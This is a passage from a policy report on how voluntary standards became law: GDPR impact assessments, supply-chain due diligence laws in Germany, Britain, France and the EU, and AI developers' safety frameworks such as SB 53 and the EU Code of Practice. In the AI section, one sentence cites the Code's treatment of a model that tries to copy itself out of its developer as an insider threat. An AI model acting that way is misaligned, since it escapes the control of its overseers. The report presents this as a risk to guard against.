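| Outside review | Report to the authority six weeks before use | Report available to the authority six weeks before use | The controller consults the authority if high risk remains; the authority can also ask for the assessment |
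| Publication | A summary, or information on the initial analysis, for those affected | A summary | Not required |
| Consequence of a bad result | The company should not use the system yet | The company should not use the system yet | The authority can advise changes or prohibit the data use |
| Consequence of a breach | None | None | A fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

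The RFID framework and Article 35 share a basic sequence of describing the system, assessing its risks and choosing safeguards. Both allow one assessment to cover several similar systems and call for a review when the risks change. Article 35 requires consulting the people affected only "where appropriate", and the framework had a similar qualification.

EU legislators extended the duty from one technology to the whole economy and added fines for breaching it. They also required controllers to assess whether they need the data and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. The RFID framework partly covered these questions through its privacy targets, but did not make them a separate step. The old recommendation, however, asked companies to make every RFID assessment available to a regulator in advance. Under the GDPR, a controller must consult the regulator only if it concludes that it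 cannot sufficiently reduce a high risk, so its own judgement largely determines whether anyone outside the organisation sees the assessment.

The law did not require controllers to publish their assessments, and the authorities briefly tried to fill that gap. In the first version of its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, from April 2017, the Article 29 Working Party answered the question of whether controllers should publish with "Yes, either in full or in part". In the October version, it said that publication was not a legal requirement, although a summary could build trust.

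The final guidelines list the RFID framework and the smart-meter template as examples of existing methods, along with general ones from Germany, Spain, France and Britain. The British one is the code of practice that the ICO issued in 2014 to replace its handbook. Controllers may choose any method that meets the guidelines' criteria, so a company using the RFID framework might have to add a proper test of necessity. The framework also became the basis of a European technical standard, according to *Information technology*, from the Belgian standards body NBN.

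The dates suggest that Article 35 did not derive from the RFID industry's framework. When the Commission announced in November 2010 that it would consider making impact assessments compulsory in certain cases, the only RFID text was the one that the authorities had rejected. The 1995 directive had already required authorities to check especially risky uses of data in advance, which is a likely source of the GDPR's rule on consultation. The four-step sequence came from general risk management, and legislators could have found it there without help from industry. The RFID episode probably gave officials practice in judging such methods and showed that companies could accept one.

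Article 35 required much more than companies had been doing. Compared with what the Commission had asked of RFID companies, it was stricter on penalties but looser on disclosure. Requiring millions of organisations to hand over every assessment might have been unworkable, since regulators already doubted that they could read the reports from a single technology. Requiring organisations to publish a summary, however, would not have added to regulators' work.

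### Practice since 2018

Nobody knows how many assessments organisations have carried out under Article 35, because they don't have to publish or register them. Research on the quality of these assessments is also limited. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya et al., 2024) reviewed 45 studies of privacy assessments in practice, from before and after the GDPR. Only four were quantitative, and many of the others had weak methods. The review could not establish whether assessments make systems more private.

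Published enforcement cases show that regulators sometimes examine the content of an assessment. In 2019 the Swedish authority fined a school board 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) for using facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. Its reasons included the board's inadequate assessment and failure to consult the authority beforehand. In 2020 the Finnish authority fined a water company €16,000 for tracking employees' vehicles without an assessment. Both fines were far below the maximum and concerned fairly small organisations.

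In 2023 the ICO challenged Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over its assessment of a chatbot popular with teenagers. Snap wrote a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in 2024 without a penalty. The threat of enforcement clearly improved the assessment, but it is harder to tell whether it made the chatbot safer.

Courts have not always accepted a completed assessment as proof of compliance. South Wales Police had assessed its use of facial recognition cameras under a similar duty in British policing law. In 2019 the High Court found the assessment adequate and held that judges should not second-guess a conscientious assessment. A year later the Court of Appeal disagreed because the police had wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe anyone's right to privacy.

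### Is compliance only symbolic?

The American legal scholar Ari Waldman argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that companies have turned privacy law into paperwork. He applies Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, which holds that judges come to accept employers' own procedures as evidence of compliance. Drawing on interviews and other research in the privacy profession, he describes companies that treat privacy law mainly as a source of legal risk to themselves and respond with policies, training and impact assessments that leave a record for regulators. Software firms sell tools that automate much of this work, and the tools' designers in effect decide what the law requires. An assessment can then become a form that someone fills in after the engineers have designed the product.

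Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in an earlier study, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed privacy officers at leading companies in the United States and four European countries, and found the strongest practices in the United States and Germany, where privacy officers had real influence over business decisions. In their account, broad legal duties helped because companies could not satisfy them by completing a checklist and needed experts to work out what active regulators would expect.

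The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bamberger and Mulligan chose well-regarded firms and interviewed senior specialists, who may overestimate their own influence. In an earlier study, Waldman interviewed engineers and other less senior staff, many of whom said that privacy played little part in their design work. A company could have an influential privacy officer and still build products with little thought for privacy. Neither study measured what happened to people's data, and most of the research was done too early to judge the GDPR. The South Wales case fits both accounts, since one court deferred to the assessment and a higher court examined its contents.

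### The same duty in two American agencies

Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008) offers better evidence on why some assessments are more than paperwork, because it compares two agencies under the same law. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires US federal agencies to assess the privacy effects of new information systems that handle personal data and, where practicable, to publish the result. Both agencies planned to put RFID chips in travel documents, the State Department in passports and the Department of Homeland Security in the forms it gave to some foreign visitors.

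The State Department produced a brief assessment that barely covered the risks of the technology. In 2005 it invited comments on the passport plan and received 2,335, of which 98.5% were negative. It added a shielded cover and a lock on the chip's data only after this criticism. Homeland Security produced a far more detailed assessment, and the chip it used held only a number that was meaningless without access to a secure database.

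Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference mainly to Homeland Security's privacy staff and organisation, which had no equivalent at the State Department. A statute had given Homeland Security a chief privacy officer, who had experience in the field and a specialist staff. The visitor programme had its own privacy officer, who worked alongside its managers, and an advisory committee of outsiders examined the department's work.

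Two cases cannot rule out other explanations. Homeland Security was a new department whose surveillance powers worried many people, so it had more reason to be careful. But the comparison shows that the wording of a duty to assess does not determine how well an agency carries it out. The GDPR similarly requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer and bars them from dismissing that officer for doing the job.

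Outsiders have little power to enforce the American duty. In 2017 a federal appeal court held that the privacy group EPIC could not sue over a missing assessment, because Congress had meant the Act to protect individuals' privacy and EPIC had not shown that kind of harm.

### Common lists and a common template

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Each national authority now keeps its own list of data uses that require an assessment. The proposal would replace these lists with EU-wide lists of uses that do and do not require one, and add a common template and method. The European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Working Party in 2018, would draft the lists, template and method, and the Commission would adopt them. In February 2026 the board and the EU's own data protection supervisor welcomed the idea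 of common lists and templates.

The proposal would further reduce industry's control over the assessment method. In 2009 the Commission asked companies to write a method for regulators to endorse, and since 2018 controllers have been free to choose their own within the regulators' criteria. Officials could also update a common template without amending the GDPR, which would make its contents harder to entrench. A template could make poor assessments easier to spot, because regulators would be comparing assessments in the same format. It could also encourage the form-filling that Waldman describes. The proposal would not require controllers to publish the completed form.

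Britain, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, came close to loosening the duty. A government bill would have replaced impact assessments with a simpler "assessment of high risk processing", but it lapsed when the 2024 election was called. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which revived much of that bill, left the duty in place.

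## What happened when supply-chain due diligence became binding?

Most laws on supply-chain due diligence grew out of voluntary texts that the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, issued in 2011. Germany gave companies until 2020 to act on them voluntarily and measured how many did. Britain required companies only to report. The EU passed a demanding law in 2024, then cut it back before any company had to obey it.

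### The UN and OECD texts

The UN Human Rights Council adopted the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights by consensus in June 2011, after several years of research and consultation led by the Harvard professor John Ruggie. The 31 principles cover states' duty to protect human rights, companies' responsibility to respect them, and people's access to a remedy when their rights are abused. They created no new obligations in international law and gave nobody the power to penalise a company.

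Due diligence under the principles also covers harm linked to a company only through its business relationships. If a clothing brand learns that a supplier locks its fire exits during shifts, the brand should press the supplier to unlock them, and join with other customers if it has too little influence alone. It should drop the supplier only as a last resort, since leaving would not help the workers.

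The OECD added the same ideas to its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises in 2011 and published detailed guidance on minerals from conflict areas. In 2018 it issued general guidance for all industries, with six steps: adopt a policy, identify harm, prevent or end it, track the results, communicate them, and help repair any harm the company has caused. Governments that have signed up to the guidelines run offices that hear complaints against companies, but these offices cannot force a company to do anything.

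Intergovernmental bodies wrote the voluntary standards for supply-chain due diligence, whereas industry wrote the first draft of the RFID privacy framework. The due diligence standards described what companies ought to do, which was well beyond what most companies did. A law could therefore copy the voluntary text closely and still be demanding for the leading firms.

### Germany's target for voluntary action

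The German government adopted a national action plan for carrying out the UN principles in December 2016, after a consultation of almost two years. CSR in Deutschland's *Original version of the NAP*, the plan's English text on a government website, lists three business federations, two networks of charities and the trade union confederation among the steering group's members. The government expected every company to practise due diligence suited to its size, industry and place in the supply chain. It named five elements of due diligence: a policy statement, a procedure for identifying harm, measures to prevent harm, reporting, and a way for people to complain.

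Under the plan, at least half of all companies in Germany with more than 500 employees should have built the five elements into their business by 2020. If they missed that target, the government would "consider further action, which may culminate in legislative measures". The parties that formed a new coalition in March 2018 went further, promising a national law, and support for an EU one, if a review in 2020 found that voluntary action was not enough.

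Companies therefore knew the deadline, the pass mark and the likely consequence of failure years ahead. British ministers, by contrast, decided only in hindsight that their voluntary pay scheme had failed. But the German test had no control group, and nobody had measured what companies were doing before the government made its threat, so the results cannot show whether the threat led more companies to act.

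### How the survey worked and what it found

The Federal Foreign Office hired a consortium led by the audit firm EY. According to the ministry's *Final Report of the NAP Monitoring* (2020), the consortium interviewed 30 companies and nine representatives of outside groups in 2018 to develop a questionnaire, then surveyed random samples of companies in 2019 and 2020. A company passed only if it met the requirements on all five elements or gave a good reason for not meeting one ("comply or explain").

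The consortium compared the answers with public sources, looked for contradictions and contacted companies to clear them up. It had planned to question outsiders about any that remained, but did not, because companies had explained all the relevant ones to its satisfaction. It did not inspect any procedures on site.

For the decisive survey in 2020, the consortium counted 7,396 companies of the right size and contacted 2,254 of them. According to the Auswärtiges Amt's interim report, *Zwischenbericht Erhebungsphase 2020* (2020), 455 of those contacted answered, about one in five. That was more than the 363 needed for a representative result.

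| Result | 2019 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Met the requirements | 17–19% | 13–17% |
| Fell short but "on the right track" | 9–12% | 10–12% |
| Had a firm plan to meet them by the end of 2020 | 2–3% | Under 1% |

The three groups together still come to less than 30% for 2020. The Federal Foreign Office attributes the drop between the two years to better data in 2020, which allowed the statisticians to correct more fully for differences between the companies that answered and those that did not. The drop therefore does not mean that companies got worse.

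The true share of companies meeting the requirements may be even lower, because the companies that answered reported on themselves and had evidently thought about the subject more than the rest. About two-thirds of them had a human rights policy statement, compared with 48% of all those contacted, according to Forum Menschenrechte's *Stellungnahme zum dritten Zwischenbericht des Monitorings deutscher Unternehmen zur Erhebungsphase 2020* (2020). These biases matter little for the verdict, since they would raise the result and it was still far below 50%.

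Companies did best on the elements that are easiest to document. In 2020, between 56% and 63% passed on reporting and on complaints procedures, but only 20% to 24% passed on identifying harm and 21% to 25% on measures to prevent it. Around half had no human rights risk analysis, and others analysed only their own workplaces, not their suppliers. A company that does not know its risks cannot report on them properly, so some of those that passed on reporting probably had reports with little substance. The Auswärtiges Amt acknowledges that without a risk analysis, the consortium could judge the later elements only to a limited extent.

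Members of industry-wide human rights initiatives did better than average, but fewer than half of them passed. Joining an initiative may have improved their practice, or companies that already cared about human rights may have been more likely to join.

### The fight over the method

Supporters and opponents of a law fought over how to measure the result because it could trigger one. In *Verwässern* (2020), the campaign group Initiative Lieferkettengesetz published letters between ministries and business federations, obtained through freedom of information requests. The group wanted a law and chose which letters to quote, but the quotations are specific.

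In August 2019 the economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to the association of chambers of commerce listing the "significant improvements" his ministry had won. The survey would score fewer questions and give companies more room to explain why they had not complied. It would leave out incomplete questionnaires, which EY had meant to count as failures. The government had also postponed a statistical check for bias among respondents. A month later the Federation of German Industries (BDI) welcomed the compromise.

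In December 2019 the labour and development ministers, Hubertus Heil and Gerd Müller, announced that fewer than a fifth of companies had passed the first survey. Altmaier's ministry then cast doubt on the questionnaire it had helped to negotiate. The business federations called for easier criteria and a later second survey, which would have pushed any debate about a law into the 2021 election year. The employers' federation threatened not to encourage companies to take part. In late February 2020 the ministries agreed to go ahead with only slight changes, and in March the BDI and several industry associations urged companies to answer.

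Campaigners also criticised the survey. Forum Menschenrechte, with trade unions and other groups, objected that a company could pass some questions by considering only core labour standards, or only the risks to its own employees. The Federal Foreign Office accepts that passing the survey did not necessarily mean following the UN principles. Initiative Lieferkettengesetz cites an employers' website's count of 596 completed questionnaires and says it heard that the consortium had discarded almost a quarter of them, but the Foreign Office states that the consortium evaluated every questionnaire it received.

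German companies fell far short of what was needed to forestall a law. The free-rider problem is a likely reason, since one company among more than 7,000 could hardly affect whether half of them complied. The survey was also anonymous, so companies got no public credit for making the effort and faced no embarrassment for doing nothing. The federations could not carry out due diligence on their members' behalf, but they could lobby for all of them over the questionnaire, which was also much cheaper.

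### The German Supply Chain Act

Heil and Müller invoked the coalition's promise as soon as the 2020 figures came out, and Chancellor Angela Merkel backed a law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany*. The two ministers agreed on the main points with Altmaier in February 2021, and the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act became law that July. It took effect in January 2023 for companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, and a year later for those with at least 1,000.

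The Act turned most of the plan's five elements into legal duties. Companies must analyse their risks every year, adopt a policy statement, take preventive measures, act when they find a violation, and run a complaints procedure. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) enforces these duties and can fine the largest companies up to 2% of annual turnover. Authorities can also exclude serious offenders from public contracts. These are duties of effort, so a company that has done what it reasonably can is not in breach if a supplier still abuses its workers.

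The Act required much more than most companies were doing, but it was looser than the action plan, which had applied to companies of every size and to the whole supply chain. The Act applied only to larger firms, and they had to investigate beyond their direct suppliers only when they had solid indications of a violation. It also ruled out any new right for victims to claim damages.

Business groups used the voluntary plan to argue for a weaker law. The BDI told parliament that the bill went far beyond both the action plan and the UN principles. The chemical industry association, VCI, wanted the law to protect the same rights as the plan. Firms trying to entrench a voluntary standard would behave this way, but most firms had not met the standard while it was voluntary. Campaigners treated the same texts as a minimum, and Forum Menschenrechte had demanded that the law not fall below them.

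The voluntary phase supports the strengthening hypothesis on one point. Ministers who wanted a law had an official finding that companies would not act without one, and their opponents had helped write the method that produced it. But the phase probably also delayed the law. France passed a broad due diligence law in March 2017, three months after the German plan, without first testing whether companies would comply voluntarily.

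### How British business helped write a mild law

The British Parliament passed the Modern Slavery Act in 2015. *The domestic politics of corporate accountability legislation* (LeBaron and Rühmkorf, 2019) examines how the Act came to require so little of companies. It draws on 157 statements of evidence to Parliament, interviews with 20 people involved, and 15 shorter conversations held once the text was final.

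Legislators considered three models. The strictest followed the Bribery Act 2010, under which a company can be guilty of an offence if someone associated with it pays a bribe. It would have made a company criminally liable for forced labour at a supplier unless the company could prove it had adequate preventive procedures. A milder model would have made companies cover slavery in the strategic report that company law already required. The mildest copied a Californian law, in force since 2012, under which large retailers and manufacturers publish what they do about slavery in their supply chains.

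Parliament adopted a looser version of the Californian model. Companies that do business in Britain and have a turnover of at least £36 million must publish an annual statement on the steps they have taken against slavery. The Act lists optional topics for the statement, and a company that has taken no steps can comply by stating that. A minister can ask a court to order a company to publish its statement, but the Act provides no fine for failing to publish one.

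Businesses were divided over the reporting duty, and a coalition of multinationals, including IKEA and Amazon, campaigned for it. Many of them already had to report in California, so the British duty would cost them little. David Arkless, who led the effort, told the researchers, "we've taken the California act and we rewrote it in the United Kingdom." The coalition also recruited charities, some of which had at first distrusted it. According to LeBaron and Rühmkorf, the coalition wanted to prevent anything stricter, such as a criminal offence.

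British manufacturers and their trade associations opposed any duty on supply chains. In October 2013, while Parliament was working on the bill, a labour providers' association launched a voluntary programme called Stronger Together, with money from large supermarkets. It offered companies guidance and training on forced labour. Speakers mentioned it 15 times in the parliamentary hearings, often to argue that a law would be redundant. When Parliament asked how many participants had found forced labour, the programme's coordinator said that none had reported any, but that over 90% of workshop attendees planned to take the recommended actions.

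LeBaron and Rühmkorf conclude that companies used voluntary programmes and support for a mild law to displace a stricter one. Among their evidence that a stricter law was possible is an interview with Lord Stunell, a member of the parliamentary committee, who said the choice had been open. But the government dropped the supply-chain section from the revised bill it published in summer 2014. The multinationals protested in a national newspaper, and the section came back. By then the realistic alternative to a weak duty may have been no duty at all, in which case the multinationals' coalition made the law stronger than it would otherwise have been. A single case cannot settle whether the alternative was a stricter law or no duty, and LeBaron and Rühmkorf describe their study as exploratory.

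The duty has proved hard to strengthen. In September 2020 the government promised to make the suggested topics compulsory, but five years later it had not introduced a bill to do so. This fits the definition of entrenchment better than anything in the German case.

### Did the type of law change company policies?

In *Steering CSR Through Home State Regulation*, LeBaron and Rühmkorf compared the effects of the Bribery Act and the Modern Slavery Act on the same 25 companies from the FTSE 100, an index of the largest firms on the London stock exchange. They read the companies' codes of conduct, annual responsibility reports and supplier contracts. They found that the Bribery Act, which imposes criminal liability, appeared to bring deeper changes in corporate strategy than the Modern Slavery Act, which only requires a report.

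The comparison is useful because it looks at the same companies under both laws, but the laws differ in more than their penalties. The Bribery Act had been in force several years longer. Bribery is also easier for a company to control, since its own staff or agents usually pay the bribe, whereas forced labour tends to occur several suppliers away. And a clause in a supplier's contract does not show that anyone checks whether the supplier obeys it.

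### Conflict minerals and the OECD's guidance

Two laws on minerals directly used the OECD's guidance. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo have long raised money by controlling or taxing mines. In July 2010, section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a US law on financial regulation, required companies that report to the stock market regulator to disclose whether they used tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold from Congo or its neighbours.

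The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued the detailed rule in August 2012. A phone maker, for example, must first make a reasonable inquiry into where its metals came from. If it has reason to believe that they may come from the region, it must trace their source and route using a nationally or internationally recognised framework. The SEC noted that the OECD's guidance was the only such framework available. The voluntary guidance therefore became compulsory in practice for American companies little more than a year after the OECD adopted it. But the rule imposed only process duties, so a company could keep buying from a mine that funded a militia as long as it reported its findings.

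The rule then weakened, although the statute did not change. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that requiring companies to declare that their products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff stopped expecting an independent audit unless a company chose to describe a product as conflict-free. In April 2017 they announced they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the due diligence part of their reports.

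In March 2014 the European Commission proposed a voluntary scheme under which importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold could certify themselves as responsible. The European Parliament voted for compulsory rules the following year, and the resulting 2017 regulation has bound importers above set volumes since January 2021. It follows the OECD's five steps for due diligence on minerals, which include independent audits, and covers conflict areas anywhere in the world. It applies only to importers of ores and metals, so a company that imports finished phones has no duties under it.

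The regulation also lets an association that runs a due diligence scheme ask the Commission to recognise the scheme as equivalent to the regulation's requirements. The Commission judges the scheme against the OECD guidance and can withdraw recognition if it falls short. Importers stay responsible for their own compliance. Industry can therefore supply the method, but a public authority decides whether it is good enough, much as Europe's data protection authorities did with the RFID framework.

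### From the French law to the EU directive

France's 2017 law followed the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. It requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, to publish a "vigilance plan" and carry it out. The plan must map the risks to people and the environment in the company's own operations and among its regular suppliers. No regulator enforces the law, but campaigners, unions and others affected can ask a court to order a better plan, and victims can claim damages for harm that a proper plan would have prevented. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its mapping of risks.

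The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which came into force in July 2024, went further than any of the national laws. Its duties follow a six-step cycle like the OECD's, as DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* explains. The EU added supervisory authorities in every member state, fines, and a right to compensation for people harmed because a company deliberately or negligently failed in its duties. It also required companies to adopt plans to align their business with climate targets, which went well beyond the UN principles.

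Political support for the directive fell within a year. The Commission proposed cuts in February 2025, in a package called Omnibus I, and that May the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for the directive to be abolished. The EU first postponed the initial deadlines by a year, according to White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned*. Parliament approved the main changes in December 2025 and national governments approved them in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. The changes came into force on 18 March 2026.

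| Provision | Directive as passed in 2024 | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | At least 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | 26 July 2028 |
| Companies must comply from | July 2027 to July 2029, largest first | July 2029 |
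| Damages for victims | A right to compensation across the EU | Only where national law provides it |
| Fines | Maximum of at least 5% of worldwide turnover | Maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Climate plan | Required | Not required |

CSR in Deutschland's *Omnibus 1 directive comes into force* describes the new thresholds, the cap on fines and the loss of EU-wide liability, and Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026) gives the 2028 deadline. A review clause requires the EU to consider later whether to cover more companies again.

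The environmental law group ClientEarth objects in *CSDDD after Omnibus I* that the EU revised the directive before anyone had fully implemented it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the revision a massive rollback but still considers the directive a landmark, because very large companies will have to look for harm throughout their supply chains, not just among direct suppliers.

Supporters of the cuts argue that strict rules hurt poor countries because companies stop buying from places where suppliers are hard to check. iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung*, from a German business-funded research institute, notes that Germany's goods imports from developing countries fell by 22% in 2023, the year its Act took effect. That is weak evidence on its own, because Germany's total imports also fell that year as energy prices dropped and the economy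 shrank, and the Act then covered only companies with at least 3,000 employees.

### The German Act since 2025

The German government has weakened its Act mainly by changing how it enforces it. In September 2025 it introduced a bill to abolish companies' annual reports and reduce the grounds for fines until Germany adopts the EU rules. The underlying due diligence duties would stay, as the chambers of commerce explain in *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act*. The economy ministry acted before parliament first debated the bill in January 2026. Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026) reports that the ministry told BAFA on 26 September 2025 to pursue only serious violations, and that the online form for the annual reports went out of use on 7 November.

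In July 2026 the governing parties agreed on a much deeper cut, which would leave the Act applying to 150 companies (van Rinsum, 2026, *Reformpaket der Koalition*). In August the broadcaster ZDF reported that the Act still applied but that the authorities hardly checked whether companies obeyed it (*Reiche bremst Lieferkettengesetz aus*). In December the government was still working to weaken the Act, while an alliance of campaigners called for stricter rules (Koch, 2026, *Lieferkettengesetz*).

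### Comparing the regimes

| Comparison point | UN principles (2011) | UK Act (2015) | French law (2017) | German Act (as passed in 2021) | EU directive (as amended in 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The company | The company, if it chooses to | The company | The company | The company |
| Trigger | Any company | £36 million turnover | 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide | 3,000 employees in Germany, then 1,000 from 2024 | 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
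| Coverage | All human rights, whole supply chain | Any steps taken against slavery | Human rights, safety and environment; regular suppliers | Human rights and some environmental harm; mainly direct suppliers | Human rights and environment; supply chain, by risk |
| Outside review | None | None | Courts, if someone complains | BAFA | National authorities |
| Publication | Expected, especially where risks are severe | Annual statement | The plan and its results | Annual report | Annual report |
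| Consequence of a bad result | The company should act | None | The company must act | The company must act | The company must act |
| Consequence of a breach | None | A court order to publish | A court order or damages | Fines and loss of public contracts | Fines; damages only under national law |

Under every regime, companies do their own assessments, as departments did under Canada's. The UN principles expect companies to act on their findings. The French, German and EU laws made this a legal duty, but the UK Act left it out. All four laws apply to fewer companies than the principles, which cover all companies but are not legally binding.

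### Did the law hold when political support fell?

The EU directive survived, but with far fewer companies in scope and weaker penalties. Legislators cut most heavily what the EU had added to the voluntary texts. They removed the right to compensation and the climate plans but kept the basic cycle of finding, preventing and reporting harm. One explanation is that governments and many companies backed the cycle after more than a decade of voluntary use, so few people wanted to attack it. Another is that liability would have cost companies the most, so they would have fought it first whether or not it came from the voluntary texts.

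In Germany and the United States, officials reduced the pressure on companies through an instruction to BAFA and a statement by the SEC's staff, while the statutes stayed in force. Comparing only the texts of the laws would miss both changes. The French law is less exposed to this risk because claimants enforce it through the courts, but it depends on someone having the money and evidence to sue.

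The British duty has been more stable than the German one, perhaps because it demands so little that companies gain almost nothing by attacking it. If that is right, a law that stays close to voluntary practice is safer from repeal but harder to improve, because few people have strong reasons to reopen it. A stricter law may achieve more while it has support, but it also has more to lose when that support fades. Two countries are too few to establish a pattern, and Germany's weak economy in the 2020s might have led any government to cut business regulation, whatever the law's origins.

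## How did AI companies' safety frameworks become law?

AI companies' safety frameworks began to turn into legal duties within two years. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. In July 2025 the EU issued a Code of Practice built around similar documents, and that September California passed a law making them compulsory for the largest developers. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws by July 2026. By comparison, Canada took about 21 years to move from a Cabinet policy on environmental assessment to a statute in force.

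The three American laws require large developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they have written, but the developers still decide how much risk is too much.

### If-then commitments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. It developed the policy with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR published a general proposal for such policies later that month. The analyst Holden Karnofsky described their common structure as "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place.

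Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report two of Karnofsky's arguments for this approach. The first is that people who disagree about whether a danger is close can still agree on what to do if it arrives. The second is that companies that adopt such commitments voluntarily can test a template for later regulation. Karnofsky, one of the idea's main advocates, therefore hoped from early on that the voluntary phase would shape the law.

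Suppose a company commits in writing to guard a model's weights more closely and block dangerous answers if the model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. The company tests each new model for that ability, and if the tests show that a model has it, the company must add the safeguards before release. The difficult cases are those where the tests are inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached one of its thresholds, so it released the model with the stronger protections as a precaution.

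OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI's thresholds now cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind says it will share information with government authorities when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels.

### The Seoul commitments

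An international summit in Seoul in May 2024 turned the practice of a few companies into an expectation for the industry. Twenty companies, including Microsoft, Meta and three Chinese developers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess their models' risks, set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "intolerable", and publish their frameworks. In their strongest promise, they agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

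Zhang and colleagues report that 12 companies had published frameworks by December 2025, but eight of the 20 signatories had not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

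Those criteria come from industries with decades of experience, and the scores measure what companies had written rather than what they did. It is fairer to compare the companies with each other. A company that matched the highest score among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54% overall. Legislators could therefore have demanded much more than any single company had promised, without exceeding what at least one company had already accepted on each criterion.

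### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature first tried to regulate these models in 2024, when only a few companies had frameworks. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by Senator Scott Wiener, also required written safety protocols, but it added much heavier duties. Before training a model, developers would have needed protections in place, including the ability to shut it down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would also have needed a yearly independent audit and had 72 hours to report safety incidents. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to verify their customers' identities.

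The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of what the developer had spent on computing to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million, the minimum for the bill's main category, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts to advise on a better approach. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation, and warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can distort what the public understands.

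Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted important parts of that report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). But it did little to address the objection in the veto message, since it still covers only the largest models and most of its duties apply only to companies with high revenue. A state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Newsom signed the bill anyway, which suggests that the duties on developers mattered more to his decision than the bill's scope did.

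### What the EU Code specifies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models extra duties. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act does not explain in detail how to do this, so the Code of Practice of July 2025 provides that detail. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office could enforce them from August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety part of the Code. Meta did not, so it must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

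A company that signs still writes its own framework and defines its own levels of risk, but the Code sets conditions for both. The company must define those levels by measurable capabilities, include at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when its models might exceed that level. It must cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Its security must at least withstand outside criminals and insiders, which under the Code include a model that tries to copy itself out of the company.

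According to METR's comparison of the Code with the American laws, signatories should also bring in independent evaluators for each new model. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 working days with a model before its release. A company can skip the independent evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. Industry objected that even this weakened duty went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on reducing risk, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

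Before selling a model in the EU, a signatory must send the AI Office a report justifying why the model's risks are acceptable, and it promises to go ahead only if it finds them acceptable. Canadian departments made the same kind of judgement about their own projects under the 1984 Order. But in the EU a regulator reads the justification, and the Act lets the European Commission demand further safeguards or the withdrawal of a model. The public learns less than the regulator, because a signatory has to publish only summaries of its framework and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

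### How SB 53 works

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, ten times the EU's usual threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

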